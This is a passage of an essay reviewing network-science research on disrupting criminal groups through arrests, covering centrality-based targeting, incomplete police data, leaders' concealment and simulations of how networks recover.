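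| Batch size | Degree, anyone | Betweenness, anyone | Degree, largest component only | Betweenness, largest component only | Full search, anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.335 | 0.266 | 0.277 | 0.260 | 0.257 |
| 2 | 0.303 | 0.269 | 0.267 | 0.275 | 0.235 |
| 3 | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.264 | 0.206 |
| 4 | 0.276 | 0.222 | 0.257 | 0.240 | 0.183 |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because larger batches lower the average by skipping some of the early measurements, when the largest component is still big.

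Targeting by betweenness works better than targeting by degree for single arrests and for batches of four. For batches of two or three, targeting by degree within the largest component works best, though with two the results are close (0.267 to 0.269). Restricting degree to the largest component keeps police from using arrests on well-connected people in fragments that have already broken away. Betweenness does worse in batches under the same restriction because, according to the researchers, it excludes people who bridge parts of the other fragments.

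Rankings can also select people who connect the same parts of the network, making some removals redundant. In the group of nine, ranking by betweenness pairs X with A or E instead of selecting the better pair, A and E. Searching through whole batches avoids this redundancy, which may be why its advantage over ranking grows with batch size.

### A database that shatters and a forum that holds

In *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves (2018) studied the most fragile network in this literature, which is also one of the largest. It comes from a Brazilian Federal Police intelligence database of 23,666 people. Two people have a tie if an officer reported that they took part in something under the same federal investigation. The largest connected component contains 9,887 people and 19,744 ties.

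Removing about 2% of the people in this component, or roughly 200, was enough to break it up, compared with 80% when people were chosen at random. Both adaptive betweenness and a module-based attack achieved this. The module-based attack divides the network into communities and then removes the people with ties between them. Removing people in order of degree worked less well, partly because the network has no very large hubs. The average person has four ties, and nobody has more than 68.

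The explanation is modularity, which measures how far ties concentrate within communities. The Brazilian network's modularity is 0.96, out of a maximum of 1. But the database covers crimes as different as drug trafficking, bank robbery and election offences, so many of its communities are probably separate cases, and a broker may simply be someone who appeared in two investigations. Removing the brokers separates the 91 communities, which average over 100 people, but can leave each one largely intact. The 2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many arrests would break up a single gang.

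Requião da Cunha and Gonçalves also question whether an arrest should count as removing a person. An imprisoned trafficker may lose trafficking contacts but keep corrupt ones, and may make new ones in prison. They therefore treat imprisonment as the loss of some ties and count only death or rehabilitation as full removal. In this network the distinction made little difference, because a module-based attack on ties also needed to remove only about 2% of them.

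The dark-web forum is at the other extreme. Between 2014 and 2016, Brazilian police monitored a site used to share child sexual abuse material, and Requião da Cunha and colleagues mapped who viewed whose posts. Only 7.4% of the 10,407 users posted material. Almost all of those who posted belonged to a core of 766 people who could all reach one another by following ties from viewer to poster. The best attack had to remove about 60% of the core to break it completely. Its robustness score was 0.347, while the eight other covert networks they compared it with scored between 0.007 and 0.13.

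This core lacks both weaknesses that targeted attacks exploit. Ties are spread fairly evenly among its members, and its modularity is only 0.16, so there are no separate communities for brokers to connect. Requião da Cunha and colleagues acknowledge that the definition of a tie also helps explain this. Viewing a post takes much less effort and trust than meeting someone to commit a crime, so users accumulate ties easily.

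Police identified and arrested 182 users, 170 of whom belonged to the core. Deleting these people from the map shrinks the core by 23%, which is within the range for random removals of the same size. The best attack would have shrunk it by 37%. The 170 themselves made up 22% of the core, so their removal disconnected almost nobody else.

The same arrests did well when measured by views. The arrested users had posted material that accounted for 58% of all views, while the same number of arrests could have covered at most 92%. The ten most-viewed users had attracted 29% of views, and police caught eight of them. Police gave priority to people who appeared to be abusing children themselves, then to heavy sharers, rather than choosing targets by network position. They were also limited to users they could identify behind the site's anonymity software.

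Taking out the hubs of this forum therefore removes much of its content without breaking its connections. But the 58% figure also comes from deleting people from a record of past views. It assumes that viewers would not have turned to other posters, and nobody could check this because a court order shut the forum down.

### Adding the cost of an arrest

Most removal tests treat every arrest as equally difficult. Darmadi, Nguyen and Wilson (2026), in *Efficient Disruption of Criminal Networks through Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithms*, instead balance two competing aims when choosing targets, making the largest component as small as possible and keeping the targets close to a police headquarters. They use distance as a proxy for travel time, staff and money. They run a separate search for each fixed number of arrests from 1 to 90.

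A genetic algorithm begins with many candidate lists of targets, keeps the better ones, and combines and alters them over hundreds of rounds. Darmadi and colleagues tried two versions. The first adds the two aims into one score with equal weights. The second keeps them separate and searches for lists that cannot be improved on one aim without getting worse on the other.

The researchers compared both methods with adaptive betweenness and with 41 real arrests in the Montagna case. The results are averages over the meeting and phone maps.

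| Choice of 41 people | Largest component left | Distance score |
|---|---|---|
| Real arrests | 9.3% | 76.7 |
| Betweenness | 4.1% | 81.5 |
| Genetic algorithm, combined score | 5.3% | 57.3 |
| Genetic algorithm, separate aims | 5.2% | 74.3 |

Darmadi and colleagues placed both the suspects and the headquarters at random, so the distances do not reflect real ones in Sicily. The comparison therefore shows that an algorithm can trade some fragmentation for lower cost, but not that the real arrests were inefficient. Removing 41 people, at least 40% of either map, breaks up most of the network whichever method selects them. When there were few arrests, and the choice of targets mattered most, simple centrality rankings fragmented the network more than either algorithm did.

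### When degree or betweenness wins

Targeting by betweenness works best when a few people connect tightly knit groups, particularly if police can recalculate it after each arrest. Targeting by degree works best when a few people hold a large share of the ties, as in the Sicilian contact network, and can also work better when police remove two or three people at a time from the largest component. If ties are dense and evenly spread, as in the dark-web core, neither ranking does much better than random removal until police have removed a large part of the group.

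The case for betweenness in Mafia networks rests on less data than the number of papers suggests. The original study of single arrests and raids, the comparison with Mafia roles, the batch-removal tests and the genetic-algorithm study all use the Montagna data. Their agreement shows that the result is stable under different methods, but the data come from one investigation of two clans.

Evidence from other networks is mixed. In the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, other methods beat betweenness on effectiveness and computing time, and collective influence was among the most consistent top performers. Yet on the merged Montagna network, collective influence did worse than counting ties.

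The formula for collective influence suggests why. In its simplest form, it subtracts one from a member's number of ties, then multiplies the result by the sum of the same quantity over all the member's contacts. In the group of nine, A scores 3 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 21, B scores 2 × (3 + 2 + 2) = 14, and X scores 1 × (3 + 3) = 6. X ranks last because scores rise with well-connected contacts, even when those contacts are all tied to one another and no one depends on the member to reach them. The measure works best in tree-like networks, which have few closed triangles, but the network of Montagna meetings has many.

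Collective influence may still work well against other covert groups. Requião da Cunha and colleagues list it as the best known attack for seven other networks, including the 11 September network and a Canadian drug-trafficking group. Since the tests take seconds, an analyst with a new map would do better to run several rankings on it than to adopt the one that performed best on the Sicilian data. The result will still depend on the map's accuracy.

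### What happens if nobody makes a new tie

In all these tests, the remaining members form no new ties, so the largest component can only shrink or stay the same. The tests therefore measure robustness but not recovery.

Keeping the map fixed affects the advice that researchers draw from removal tests. Agreste and colleagues found that one-by-one arrests did more damage than simultaneous ones, because they could update the ranking of targets after each arrest. But they add that this advantage depends on the group reacting slowly, and that judicial documents describe Mafia groups adapting at once. Arresting people one at a time also gives the group time to change in ways that make the updated ranking obsolete.

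Members' reactions can also increase the damage. Ficara and colleagues point out that an arrest may make members suspect that the arrested person has confessed or that someone close to that person is an informant. Members may then break off ties that the map still includes. A fixed map therefore cannot show whether the lasting damage from an arrest will be larger or smaller than the immediate damage.

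## Whether investigators can identify the hubs and brokers

Removal tests assume an accurate map of the network, but police have to draw that map from records of people they already suspect. The map may be months out of date by the time they act on it, and leaders may have arranged their contacts so that other people look more important.

### How investigations choose who looks central

Investigators usually start with a few main suspects and work outwards. *Effects of missing data in social networks* describes how they add people who took part in incriminating events with the main suspects, so they tend to leave out events that did not involve those suspects. Ficara, Cavallaro and colleagues (2021), in *Criminal networks analysis in missing data scenarios through graph distances*, add that a central member may look minor only because nobody tapped their phone.

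Sparrow warned of a bias towards the people police watch most closely, which *In the Shadow of Silence* (Januar, Gallagher and Koskinen, 2025) calls a "spotlight" effect. The paper argues that researchers should not treat gaps in covert networks as random. It also cites experiments in which police officers' first impression of a suspect's guilt predicted how they later judged ambiguous evidence, so the bias may also affect how police interpret what they find.

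Records of a Stockholm street gang show how much a criminal network depends on the data source used to build it. *The Complexity of Crime Network Data* (Rostami and Mondani, 2015) built one network from a police surveillance register and another from records of people suspected of the same crimes. The surveillance network has 234 people and the co-offending network has 311, but only 64 appear in both. The table ranks four of the gang's 31 current and former members by degree, with tied members sharing a rank.

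| Member | Surveillance | Co-offending | Both sources merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| M2 | no ties | 1 | 7 |
| M3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| M22 | 2 | no ties | 11 |

A 2010 police assessment named M1, M2 and M3 as the gang's leaders. M2 had the highest degree and betweenness in the co-offending network but no ties in the surveillance register. Police may still have known a lot about M2, because they kept their most sensitive intelligence, including informants' reports and phone taps, in separate registers. But an analyst using only the surveillance register would have left M2 off the target list and put M22 near the top.

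### What one unseen tie can do

Suppose that in the group of nine, D and H talk on a phone that police never discover. On the police map, X is still the only link between the two foursomes. Police know about 14 of the real network's 15 ties.

| Member | Betweenness on the police map | Actual betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 16 | 3 |
| A or E | 15 | 4 |
| D or H | 0 | 9 |
| B, C, F or G | 0 | 0 |

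A and E are now the only pair whose shortest path still has to go through X. For four other pairs, the route through X is one of two equally short routes, so each counts as a half, which gives X a total of 1 + 4 × ½ = 3. Police expect X's arrest to leave two groups of four, but all eight remaining members stay connected. Arresting A and E, the best pair to arrest according to the map, leaves six people connected instead of the expected three. D and H, who score zero on the map, are actually the two most important brokers.

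### Missing people and wrong ties

Ficara and colleagues compared the effects of missing ties and missing people in nine networks, including Mafia groups, drug traffickers and kidnappers. They scored each incomplete network by its similarity to the original, with 1 meaning identical. Deleting 2% of ties at random left a similarity of at least 0.8, while disconnecting 2% of people reduced it to about 0.2.

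The number of lost ties doesn't explain this gap, because cutting off 2% of people removes about 4% of ties on average, yet deleting 10% of ties at random still left a similarity of about 0.7. The score compares how strongly every pair of people is connected, including through others, so it drops sharply when someone is cut off from everyone. The score doesn't show whether police would choose worse targets.

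In *Garbage in garbage out?*, Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025) tested the choice of targets directly, using four criminal networks. The table includes degree centralisation, which is 1 for a star network and 0 if everyone has the same number of ties.

| Network | People | Ties | Centralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York cocaine ring | 28 | 40 | 0.84 |
| Madrid train bombers | 17 | 63 | 0.54 |
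| 'Ndrangheta group | 139 | 1,470 | 0.37 |
| London youth gangs | 54 | 315 | 0.26 |

They compared nine targeting methods. Six were centrality measures, including degree and betweenness. The other three were collective influence; a method that targets hubs within the network's densely connected core; and FINDER, a machine-learning program trained to pick targets on artificial networks. As in other removal tests, a lower score means the largest component shrinks faster. With complete maps, the average score across the nine methods was 0.108 for the cocaine ring and 0.332 for the 'Ndrangheta group.

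Yeung and colleagues simulated missing people by keeping a random share of each network's members, and repeated the test 1,000 times for each method. Scores rose almost in a straight line as more people went missing. For the 'Ndrangheta group, their regression implies that the score rises by about 0.14 when a fifth of the members are missing, making it roughly 40% worse than the average with a complete map. FINDER and collective influence worked well on complete maps but became weak on the 'Ndrangheta and London networks even when relatively few people were missing. Yeung and colleagues conclude that police would need nearly complete knowledge to dismantle these two networks.

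Some of this loss probably arises because police don't know about every member. Even with a perfect ranking of the known members, they couldn't arrest the others. Police faced this limit in the dark-web case, where their arrests did about as much structural damage as random removals.

Errors in ties did less harm, as Yeung and colleagues found when they kept everyone in the network but added, deleted or redirected some ties. One error per person made little difference. Raising the share of people with two errors each from 0% to 100% increased the score by about 0.06 for the cocaine ring but only 0.006 for the London gangs. This is probably because members of the cocaine ring have about three ties on average and those of the London gangs nearly twelve, so two errors per person change much more of the cocaine ring's structure.

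These errors were random, whereas police find people by following ties. Otsuka and Tsugawa (2019), in *Robustness of network attack strategies against node sampling and link errors*, sampled four large networks, including a map of the internet, then chose targets from the sample and removed them from the full network. Targeting by degree became much less effective when the samples were random. The loss was much smaller when the samples followed ties from node to node, because such samples tend to include the best-connected nodes. In the internet network, targeting from a 30% sample that followed ties was almost as effective as targeting from the full map.

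This suggests that Yeung and colleagues may overstate how often police miss hubs. It gives less reason to think police can find brokers, because Otsuka and Tsugawa did not test betweenness, and someone with only two contacts is harder to reach by following ties than someone with thirty. Their tests also did not account for criminals hiding contacts from investigators.

### Positions that change during an investigation

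A complete map could still produce a bad target list if it combines contacts from different periods. *The Game is the Game* (Catlin, Berlusconi and Lloyd, 2025) studied this in Operation Cicala, an Italian investigation of a group that brought cocaine and hashish from Colombia and Morocco through Spain. The data cover 612 days from November 2008 to July 2010 and contain 1,344 calls and meetings among 128 people. Police arrested a leading trafficker in mid-2009 and kept watching the others for another year.

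Catlin and colleagues used a dynamic version of Katz centrality, which counts only chains of contacts that run in chronological order. If Ann calls Bob on Monday and Bob calls Carl on Tuesday, those calls can carry news from Ann to Carl but not from Carl to Ann. They calculated each person's score over a 100-day window, moved the window forward by a week, and repeated this until the end of the investigation.

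They then used a clustering algorithm to sort people into three groups by how their ranking changed. Sixteen "coordinators" ranked fairly high throughout. A second group started in the middle and fell from October 2009, and a third mostly ranked low but rose temporarily midway through.

Degree and ordinary Katz centrality, calculated over the whole investigation, give the same ten most central people. Only six of them were coordinators, while three belonged to the group that faded and one to the group that rose. The top ten by betweenness also included six coordinators, with two people from each of the other groups. Police who used the full two-year map would therefore have used up to four of their first ten arrests on people whose importance was temporary.

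The exact split depends partly on the researchers' choice of three clusters. They also tried two and four, but three gave the result that was easiest to interpret. When they tracked betweenness in the same moving windows, the groups' average positions stayed fairly stable, so brokers' positions may change less than these results suggest. Some apparent withdrawals may also be gaps in the data. Traffickers often avoid the phone after an arrest or drug seizure, and in wiretap records someone who stops calling looks much like someone who has left.

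A police assessment of rank can also go out of date. In 2007, Swedish police placed two men at the top of the Stockholm gang, but the gang had expelled both by 2010. One of them, the gang's founder and president, had co-offending ties to only two other members by 2007.

### Leaders who avoid looking central

Leaders who know how analysts rank people could try to lower their own scores. In *How Members of Covert Networks Conceal the Identities of Their Leaders*, Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2021) prove that a network can be built so that its leaders rank below other members on degree, closeness and betweenness but still have considerable influence over the group. They also prove that finding the best way to hide leaders within an existing network is NP-complete for all three measures, so leaders face the same kind of computational difficulty as police looking for the ideal set of targets.

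The difficulty of finding the best disguise doesn't help police much, because a leader needs only a good one. *Covert Networks: How Hard is It to Hide?* (Dey and Medya, 2019) shows that near-best disguises are easy to find for degree, the number of ties a person has, but harder to find for core centrality, which measures whether someone belongs to a closely connected group. An analyst who suspects concealment therefore has a reason to check more than the number of ties.

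Yeung and colleagues applied a published concealment technique to their four networks to test whether hiding a leader also makes arrests less effective. In the two centralised networks, extensive use of the technique raised the average removal score by 0.003 to 0.15. It made almost no difference in the two less centralised networks, the 'Ndrangheta and London. The technique reduces a group's dependence on its most central person, and these two networks did not depend much on one person to begin with.

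All of this shows what is possible in theory, assuming that a leader can see much of the network and direct other people's relationships. Waniek and colleagues note that groups such as al-Qaeda and the IRA had inner circles around their leaders, but have no data showing that these circles had the structure in their model.

Leaders can also have low scores without intending to. Catlin and colleagues cite Campana's study of a human trafficking network, in which some of the "madams" had few direct ties despite their prominent role. Low-visibility brokers also appear in simulations where members change their behaviour.

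### Combining sources and adding roles

There are several ways to try to improve the network map, and the simplest is to combine different kinds of tie. In the Stockholm case, merging the two sources restored M2 to the network, but M2 ranked only seventh by degree and tenth by betweenness. The merged betweenness scores correlated at 0.86 with the surveillance data and only 0.54 with the co-offending data, so much of the bias in the surveillance register remained.

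*Multilayer Network Analysis* (2021) instead treats Montagna's meetings and phone calls as separate layers of one network, and compares three ways of calculating degree across both. The separate layers preserve the difference between someone who attends meetings and someone who makes calls. The paper ranks key people but does not test whether arresting them would do more damage than arresting those at the top of a single-layer ranking.

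Information about people's roles can correct some errors about their position. Using court files, Catlin and colleagues found that 12 of the 16 coordinators had medium status and only four had high status. Police who looked only for bosses would have missed most of the coordinators, who kept the trafficking going. But information about roles usually comes from the same files as information about ties, so it can't reveal anyone investigators never noticed.

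Analysts can also try to predict missing ties. *Link Prediction in Criminal Networks* (Berlusconi, Calderoni and colleagues, 2016) did this for the 'Ndrangheta case whose recorded network shrank between the wiretaps and the judgment. The ties that police discarded as the case progressed mostly joined people with few contacts in common. Berlusconi and colleagues reasoned that two people with many common contacts but no recorded tie probably had one that police had missed. They predicted 17 such ties and found support for 16 in the court files.

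That support was often indirect. One wholesaler had traded with three retailers through subordinates, so the researchers judged that he probably knew them. More importantly, the method finds ties inside close-knit groups, where one more tie makes little difference to fragmentation. In the group of nine, D and H have no contacts in common on the police map, so the method would give the tie between them, the one that matters, a score of zero. But in tests on artificial and real networks, Tan, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient network disintegration under incomplete information*, found that predicting missing ties before choosing targets can greatly improve the results. Whether it helps against a particular criminal group probably depends on where the missing ties are.

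### Updating the map and tolerating errors

Investigators can account for changes in position by updating the map regularly. In the Cicala data, dynamic Katz centrality detected rising and fading members earlier than degree did over the same moving windows. It also identified new key people from soon after the trafficker's arrest, but Catlin and colleagues ran the analysis years after the investigation, using the complete file. They did not test whether arresting the coordinators would break up the group. On the Montagna maps, ordinary Katz centrality was the worst guide to fragmentation, so it may be better at finding organisers than weak points.

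Updating does not solve the problem of missing ties. When Catlin and colleagues added possible unseen ties, the ordinary Katz ranking stayed fairly stable until they had altered about 20% of the network. The dynamic ranking was less reliable, especially when the added ties involved the 35% of people whom police had not watched directly. Catlin and colleagues added no new people, although missing people did the most harm in the other tests.

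Police can also choose a ranking method that still works well when the data contain errors. Otsuka and Tsugawa compared degree with collective influence after deleting real ties and adding false ones. Collective influence worked better when the map was accurate but lost its advantage as errors increased. In the internet network, where a few nodes have a very large share of the ties, an error rate of 30% barely affected any of the methods. In networks with more evenly spread ties, errors made all of the methods less effective.

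Research on vaccination also supports simple methods, since vaccination too can break up a network by removing well-chosen people. Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Immunization Strategies in Networks with Missing Data*, found that vaccinating the people with the most known contacts worked best in most cases. It did worse than acquaintance immunisation, in which health workers pick people at random and vaccinate one of their contacts, only when data on a very large part of the network were missing. Acquaintance immunisation works because people with many contacts are the most likely to be somebody's contact. *Efficient network immunization under limited knowledge* (2020) shows that looking at only a few people at a time and removing the most central one is far better than choosing at random.

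These results make a reasonable case for counting direct ties when police have a poor map of a group with strong hubs, but they don't provide an equally reliable way to find brokers. Missing one of a person's ties lowers that person's degree by one, whereas in the group of nine a single missed tie moved D and H from the top of the betweenness ranking to the bottom.

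## Simulations in which the network replaces its losses

Dealers who lose a supplier usually look for another one. A simulation that includes recovery therefore adds a rule for how the remaining members replace the people they lost, and its results can depend on that rule as much as on whom police arrest.

### One arrest, several possible successors

Suppose police arrest A in the group of nine. A's four contacts, B, C, D and X, agree on one remaining member to replace A, and each forms a tie to that person. Before the arrest, the group's global efficiency was 0.60.

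| Successor | Global efficiency | Most ties held by one member | Largest component after the best second arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.41 | 4 | 3 |
| B, C or D | 0.61 | 4 | 4 |
| X | 0.68 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.73 | 7 | 3 |
| F, G or H | 0.75 | 7 | 4 |

Whoever takes over, the group ends up more efficient than before the arrest. If B takes over, the gain is negligible because the group is now just a smaller copy of itself. If E or H does, one person is tied to everyone else, so any message takes at most two steps.

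That can make the group easier to attack. If E took over, E's arrest would split the group into pieces of three, three and one, and E could identify all seven others to the police. If H took over instead, H would have as many ties, but H's arrest would still leave four people connected, because X has kept the old tie to E.

### The Dutch cannabis network

Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014), in *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption*, simulated this kind of recovery in a real network of Dutch cannabis growers. According to Public Safety Canada's *Organized Crime* (2016), they combined two datasets covering January 2008 to January 2012. One held police intelligence from informants and closed organised crime cases, and the other held arrest records from the same region. The combined network spanned several criminal markets, and the researchers kept only the people involved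 in growing cannabis.

Duijn and colleagues then worked out the value chain, the series of steps that an illegal business has to complete, each of which needs particular information, goods and skills. Some roles were common and well connected, so a group that lost someone in one of them could easily find a replacement. But coordinators and the owners of growshops, which sell cultivation equipment, held the chain together. The researchers judged both vulnerable to targeting by position and by skill, as were specialists such as the people who tamper with a growing site's electricity supply.

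The simulations compared five strategies for removing people: two chose targets by position, two chose them by skill or role, and one chose them at random. After each removal, the arrested person's contacts had to find a replacement through their social network. *The Paradox of Intervention* (2025) describes three recovery rules: one favoured candidates with many ties, one favoured those at a short social distance, and one picked a candidate at random.

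None of the five strategies disrupted the network effectively, and in some cases the network became more efficient. Duijn and colleagues argue that this happened because the growers had been working inefficiently and had no reason to change until arrests forced them to reorganise.

The recovery rules suggest a simpler explanation, because, as *The Paradox of Intervention* points out, paths should be expected to get shorter when replacements link people who used to be far apart and the network stays connected. The efficiency of the group of nine also rises with every possible successor, although nobody in it is trying to improve anything. Shorter paths also don't mean that the growers produced more cannabis.

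Some evidence suggests that the effect doesn't depend on guaranteed replacement. In *Structural resilience and recovery of a criminal network after disruption*, Diviák estimated which kinds of tie the members of a street gang tended to form, then used those tendencies to simulate recovery. The study tested nine ways of disrupting the gang and five recovery scenarios. Removing the most central and highest-ranking people did the most immediate damage, but in the long run the networks became more compact. This makes Duijn and colleagues' finding more credible, although the model assumes that these tendencies stay the same after an arrest.

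The failure of all five strategies also weakens the case for arresting coordinators, growshop owners and specialists. Duijn and colleagues identified these roles from the structure of the value chain, but targeting people by skill or role did not disrupt the simulated network. A role that is hard to fill may still not be a weak point if the network nearly always finds a replacement.

How often a simulated network replaces its losses depends on which people the data include. The Dutch data merge four years of records, so a candidate who looks available may have left the business years earlier, which would make recovery look too easy. Police files also miss people who could have stepped in, which would make recovery look too hard. I don't know which error is larger.

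### The case for early and repeated arrests

Duijn and colleagues found that intervention worked better against a recently established network than an older one, and they recommended acting before a network can organise itself for maximum resilience.

They also recommended that police keep making arrests. If repeated arrests make a network more efficient, they should also make it more visible over time, and give police new chances to watch it and identify the people who replace its central members. Eventually, they wrote, "cracks in the network structure will emerge". This is a prediction about real groups, and at least one trafficking group that police kept watching after an arrest became more cautious instead.

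Manzi and Calderoni simulated a cocaine group in Naples and found support for early and repeated arrests. Each simulation covered five years, and major police operations could occur every six months after the first 15 months. Groups hit in the first three of the seven possible periods were the least likely to survive. Survival was much more likely for groups hit in the last two, even when police arrested a large share of their members. Some of this difference is an artefact, because a group hit in the last period has less than a year left to fail.

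Repeated operations also reduced survival, particularly when they came close together. Among groups that put profit before caution, just over 40% survived a single operation that arrested about a fifth of the members, and about 30% survived several operations.

Early arrests are hard to target, however, because police know least about a group when it is new and are least able to identify its hubs and brokers. Manzi and Calderoni's simulations avoid this problem by having police arrest members at random. The results therefore support early arrests in general, but they don't show that police could pick the right targets early.

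### Immediate damage and time to recovery

The arrest that does the most damage on the first day may not do the most damage overall. If one arrest halves a group's sales for two weeks and another cuts them by a fifth for ten weeks, the group loses the equivalent of one week's normal sales from the first arrest and two from the second.

Duxbury and Haynie (2019), in *Criminal network security*, measured both a network's robustness and the time it took to recover. They applied an agent-based model to a range of real criminal networks from a public collection to compare the immediate and long-term effects of different removal strategies. In their model, new ties depend on trust as well as need. They also distinguished groups that put profit first from groups that put security first, because they suspected that the best strategy depends on the group's goals.

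According to Manzi and Calderoni, the main contrast was that security made groups more robust but slower and less able to adapt. A secure group might therefore lose little when police arrest one person, but take a long time to recover. A study that measured the damage only on the day of the arrest would underrate the value of attacking such a group and overrate that of attacking a profit-driven group that breaks up easily and soon recovers.

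Manzi and Calderoni object that Duxbury and Haynie's network types are stylised and fixed in advance, and that the same general rules for disruption and adaptation apply to all of them. A real group could become more cautious after its first arrest and so move from one type to the other.

### An online drug market under attack

Duxbury and Haynie's 2020 model uses much more complete data than police files provide. They recorded sales on Silk Road 3.1, a market where people used anonymising software to order drugs by post, while it was still running. The data cover all 16,847 exchanges among 7,295 users (7,126 buyers and 169 vendors) in the market's first 14 months.

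This market looks fragile when its network is held fixed. One tenth of the vendors took part in 56% of the exchanges. Deleting ten vendors leaves 20.3% of buyers, or about 1,450 people, with nobody to buy from, and deleting 35% of vendors dismantles the network completely.

To add recovery, Duxbury and Haynie estimated what made real buyers choose one vendor over another. Simulated buyers then got repeated chances to change their ties, and each time chose the option that most increased

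f(β, x) = Σ βₖsₖ(x).

Each sₖ is a feature of the network x, such as a vendor's sales rating, and βₖ is the weight that buyers gave to that feature in the real market. If no new tie would raise the score, the buyer makes none. Buyers who lose a vendor can therefore switch to another, but only if the alternative is attractive enough.

Duxbury and Haynie tested three kinds of attack, each at levels of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%:

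- A targeted attack deletes the vendors with the most customers.
- A weak-link attack deletes the buyers with the fewest ties. This resembles police sweeps of street markets that arrest many minor dealers and users.
- A signal attack lowers every vendor's cumulative sales rating, as a flood of fake reviews might.

The researchers ran each version 100 times and compared the results with 100 simulations without an attack. At the lowest level, targeted attacks made no significant difference to the number of exchanges. Weak-link attacks reduced exchanges by 13.2% and signal attacks by 13.1%, or roughly 750 exchanges each. From the second level upwards, targeted attacks worked much better, and at high levels they prevented more exchanges than either weak-link or signal attacks.

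On the fixed map, deleting ten vendors cuts off a fifth of all buyers. The lowest level of targeted attack in the simulations removes about 34 vendors, but most of the damage disappears once buyers can choose new vendors.

A level of 20% means about 34 vendors in a targeted attack but about 1,400 buyers in a weak-link attack, so comparing the two at the same level is not entirely fair. To judge which attack is the better use of their time, police would need to know how hard it is to find each kind of user.

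Weak-link attacks also reduce trade partly by removing buyers, which Duxbury and Haynie call incapacitation rather than deterrence. The signal attack removes nobody, so its effect is all deterrence. At the lowest level, it left 372 more buyers without any purchase, an increase of 20.4%. This happens because, under the scoring rule, cutting every rating by the same percentage keeps the vendors in the same order but makes each of them less attractive compared with not buying at all.

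Duxbury and Haynie also estimated the effect of each strategy while holding the level of attack constant. By this estimate, weak-link attacks prevented 2,404 exchanges, targeted attacks prevented 611, and the effect of signal attacks was not statistically significant. These figures are hard to reconcile with the finding that targeted attacks had the largest effect at high levels of attack, so I put more weight on the results for each level.

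Most of the change came from people at the edge of the market. Buyers with few ties had 70% higher odds of losing them all than other buyers did, while the big vendors kept most of their business. After an attack, buyers made fewer purchases and concentrated on vendors with good reputations. This is sensible for each buyer, but it makes the market depend more on a few vendors, whom police could then target.

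Duxbury and Haynie describe this as buyers becoming more cautious, but their model gives the simulated buyers no information about the attack itself. The weights in the buyers' scoring rule stay at the values estimated from the undisturbed market, and their choices change only when the visible vendors and ratings change. Real buyers might panic at news of arrests, or might ignore fake reviews once they recognised them. They could also move to another site, which a model of a single market would count as deterrence.

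The claim that attacks leave the market more vulnerable is also less well supported than the results on trade. Duxbury and Haynie base it on how much buyers concentrate on popular vendors and whether well-connected users mostly deal with poorly connected ones. Both structural indicators had made the original market look easy to disrupt, which proved misleading once buyers could respond. Duxbury and Haynie suggest using weak-link attacks to make a network more vulnerable to later attacks, but simulating the second attack would test this idea better.

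The darknet results may not apply to a group like the Dutch growers. A buyer on Silk Road 3.1 could find a new vendor by reading ratings, with no introduction and little personal risk. Someone who needs a new electrician for a cannabis farm has to find one who is willing to break the law and won't talk to police.

### Who can replace whom

Replacement is harder if the new person needs a particular skill. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* simulates a drug-making group that can recover only by finding a candidate who can fill the gap in its supply chain. The study tested its five targeting strategies and random removal, with and without such replacement. Targeting brokers, identified by their betweenness, disrupted the network in the fewest steps, ahead of removing people who held money or precursor chemicals. In the Dutch simulations, by contrast, targeting by position failed.

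Manzi and Calderoni (2024), in *The resilience of drug trafficking organizations*, used an earlier version of their Naples model to test arrests by role. They based the model on a 984-page court order against the Di Lauro clan of the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia. The order included details from 172 of the clan's account books. The simulated group starts with five traffickers who buy cocaine in bulk, five packagers who divide it into doses, and 34 retailers who sell it. It grows to about 65 members in two years, and police then arrest several of them at once.

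Unlike the Dutch growers, this group recruits new members when its workload requires them. It collapses if it runs out of money, or if police arrest everyone in a role and it can't find a replacement within 30 days. The table shows how many of 1,000 simulated groups were still active after five years. Without the large operation, 738 were.

| Role targeted | 5 arrests | 10 arrests |
|---|---|---|
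| Packagers | 483 | 547 |
| Retailers | 349 | 331 |
| Random members | 343 | 288 |
| Traffickers | 85 | 0 |

Arresting traffickers did far more damage than any other strategy because only traffickers could buy cocaine, and without it the other members had nothing to pack or sell. The small number of traffickers does not alone explain the damage, since packagers were also few. At the time of the arrests, the typical simulated group had about 15 traffickers and 13 packagers, so five arrests removed at least a third of either role.

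Nearly 97% of the groups that collapsed did so because they ran out of money, so the 30-day limit was rarely the direct cause. Money may also explain why arresting ten packagers did less harm than arresting five. Packagers earn a wage, so a group saves money by losing them if the remaining packagers can handle the work. Retailers bring in money, which would explain why their loss mattered more than earlier researchers had expected, even though they are easy to replace.

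Targeting a scarce role therefore failed in the Dutch simulations but succeeded in the Naples ones. I think this is mainly because the researchers chose different recovery rules and outcomes. A network can reconnect as soon as somebody takes over the lost ties, whereas a business can go bankrupt while it waits for a new supplier. The Naples simulations did not include arrests by degree or betweenness, so they can't show whether targeting brokers would have worked better than targeting traffickers.

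In their review of earlier simulations, Manzi and Calderoni found that allowing a network to adapt always made arrests substantially less effective. Researchers who compare targets in a fixed network will therefore probably overestimate the value of arresting each one, but by different amounts. Adaptation removes most of the value of arresting a vendor whose customers can switch to a rival in an afternoon, while arresting a trafficker with exclusive suppliers may keep most of its value.

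### Trust, money and speed

A group that recruits only trusted people has fewer candidates. Manzi and Calderoni's 2026 version of the model tests this by comparing "secure" and "efficient" groups. Secure groups choose recruits and partners mainly for trust and reliability, and buy drugs only when conditions are favourable. Efficient groups choose mainly for skill, pay more and take more risks. In both, recruitment is harder for traffickers than for retailers, each role can gain at most one new member a day, and the group can recruit only if it can afford the wages.

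In one set of simulations, every group faced the same police operation after two years.

| Share of members arrested | Efficient groups surviving | Secure groups surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.1% | 16.5% |
| 20% | 36.0% | 15.2% |
| 40% | 19.2% | 14.9% |
| 60% | 10.4% | 12.4% |

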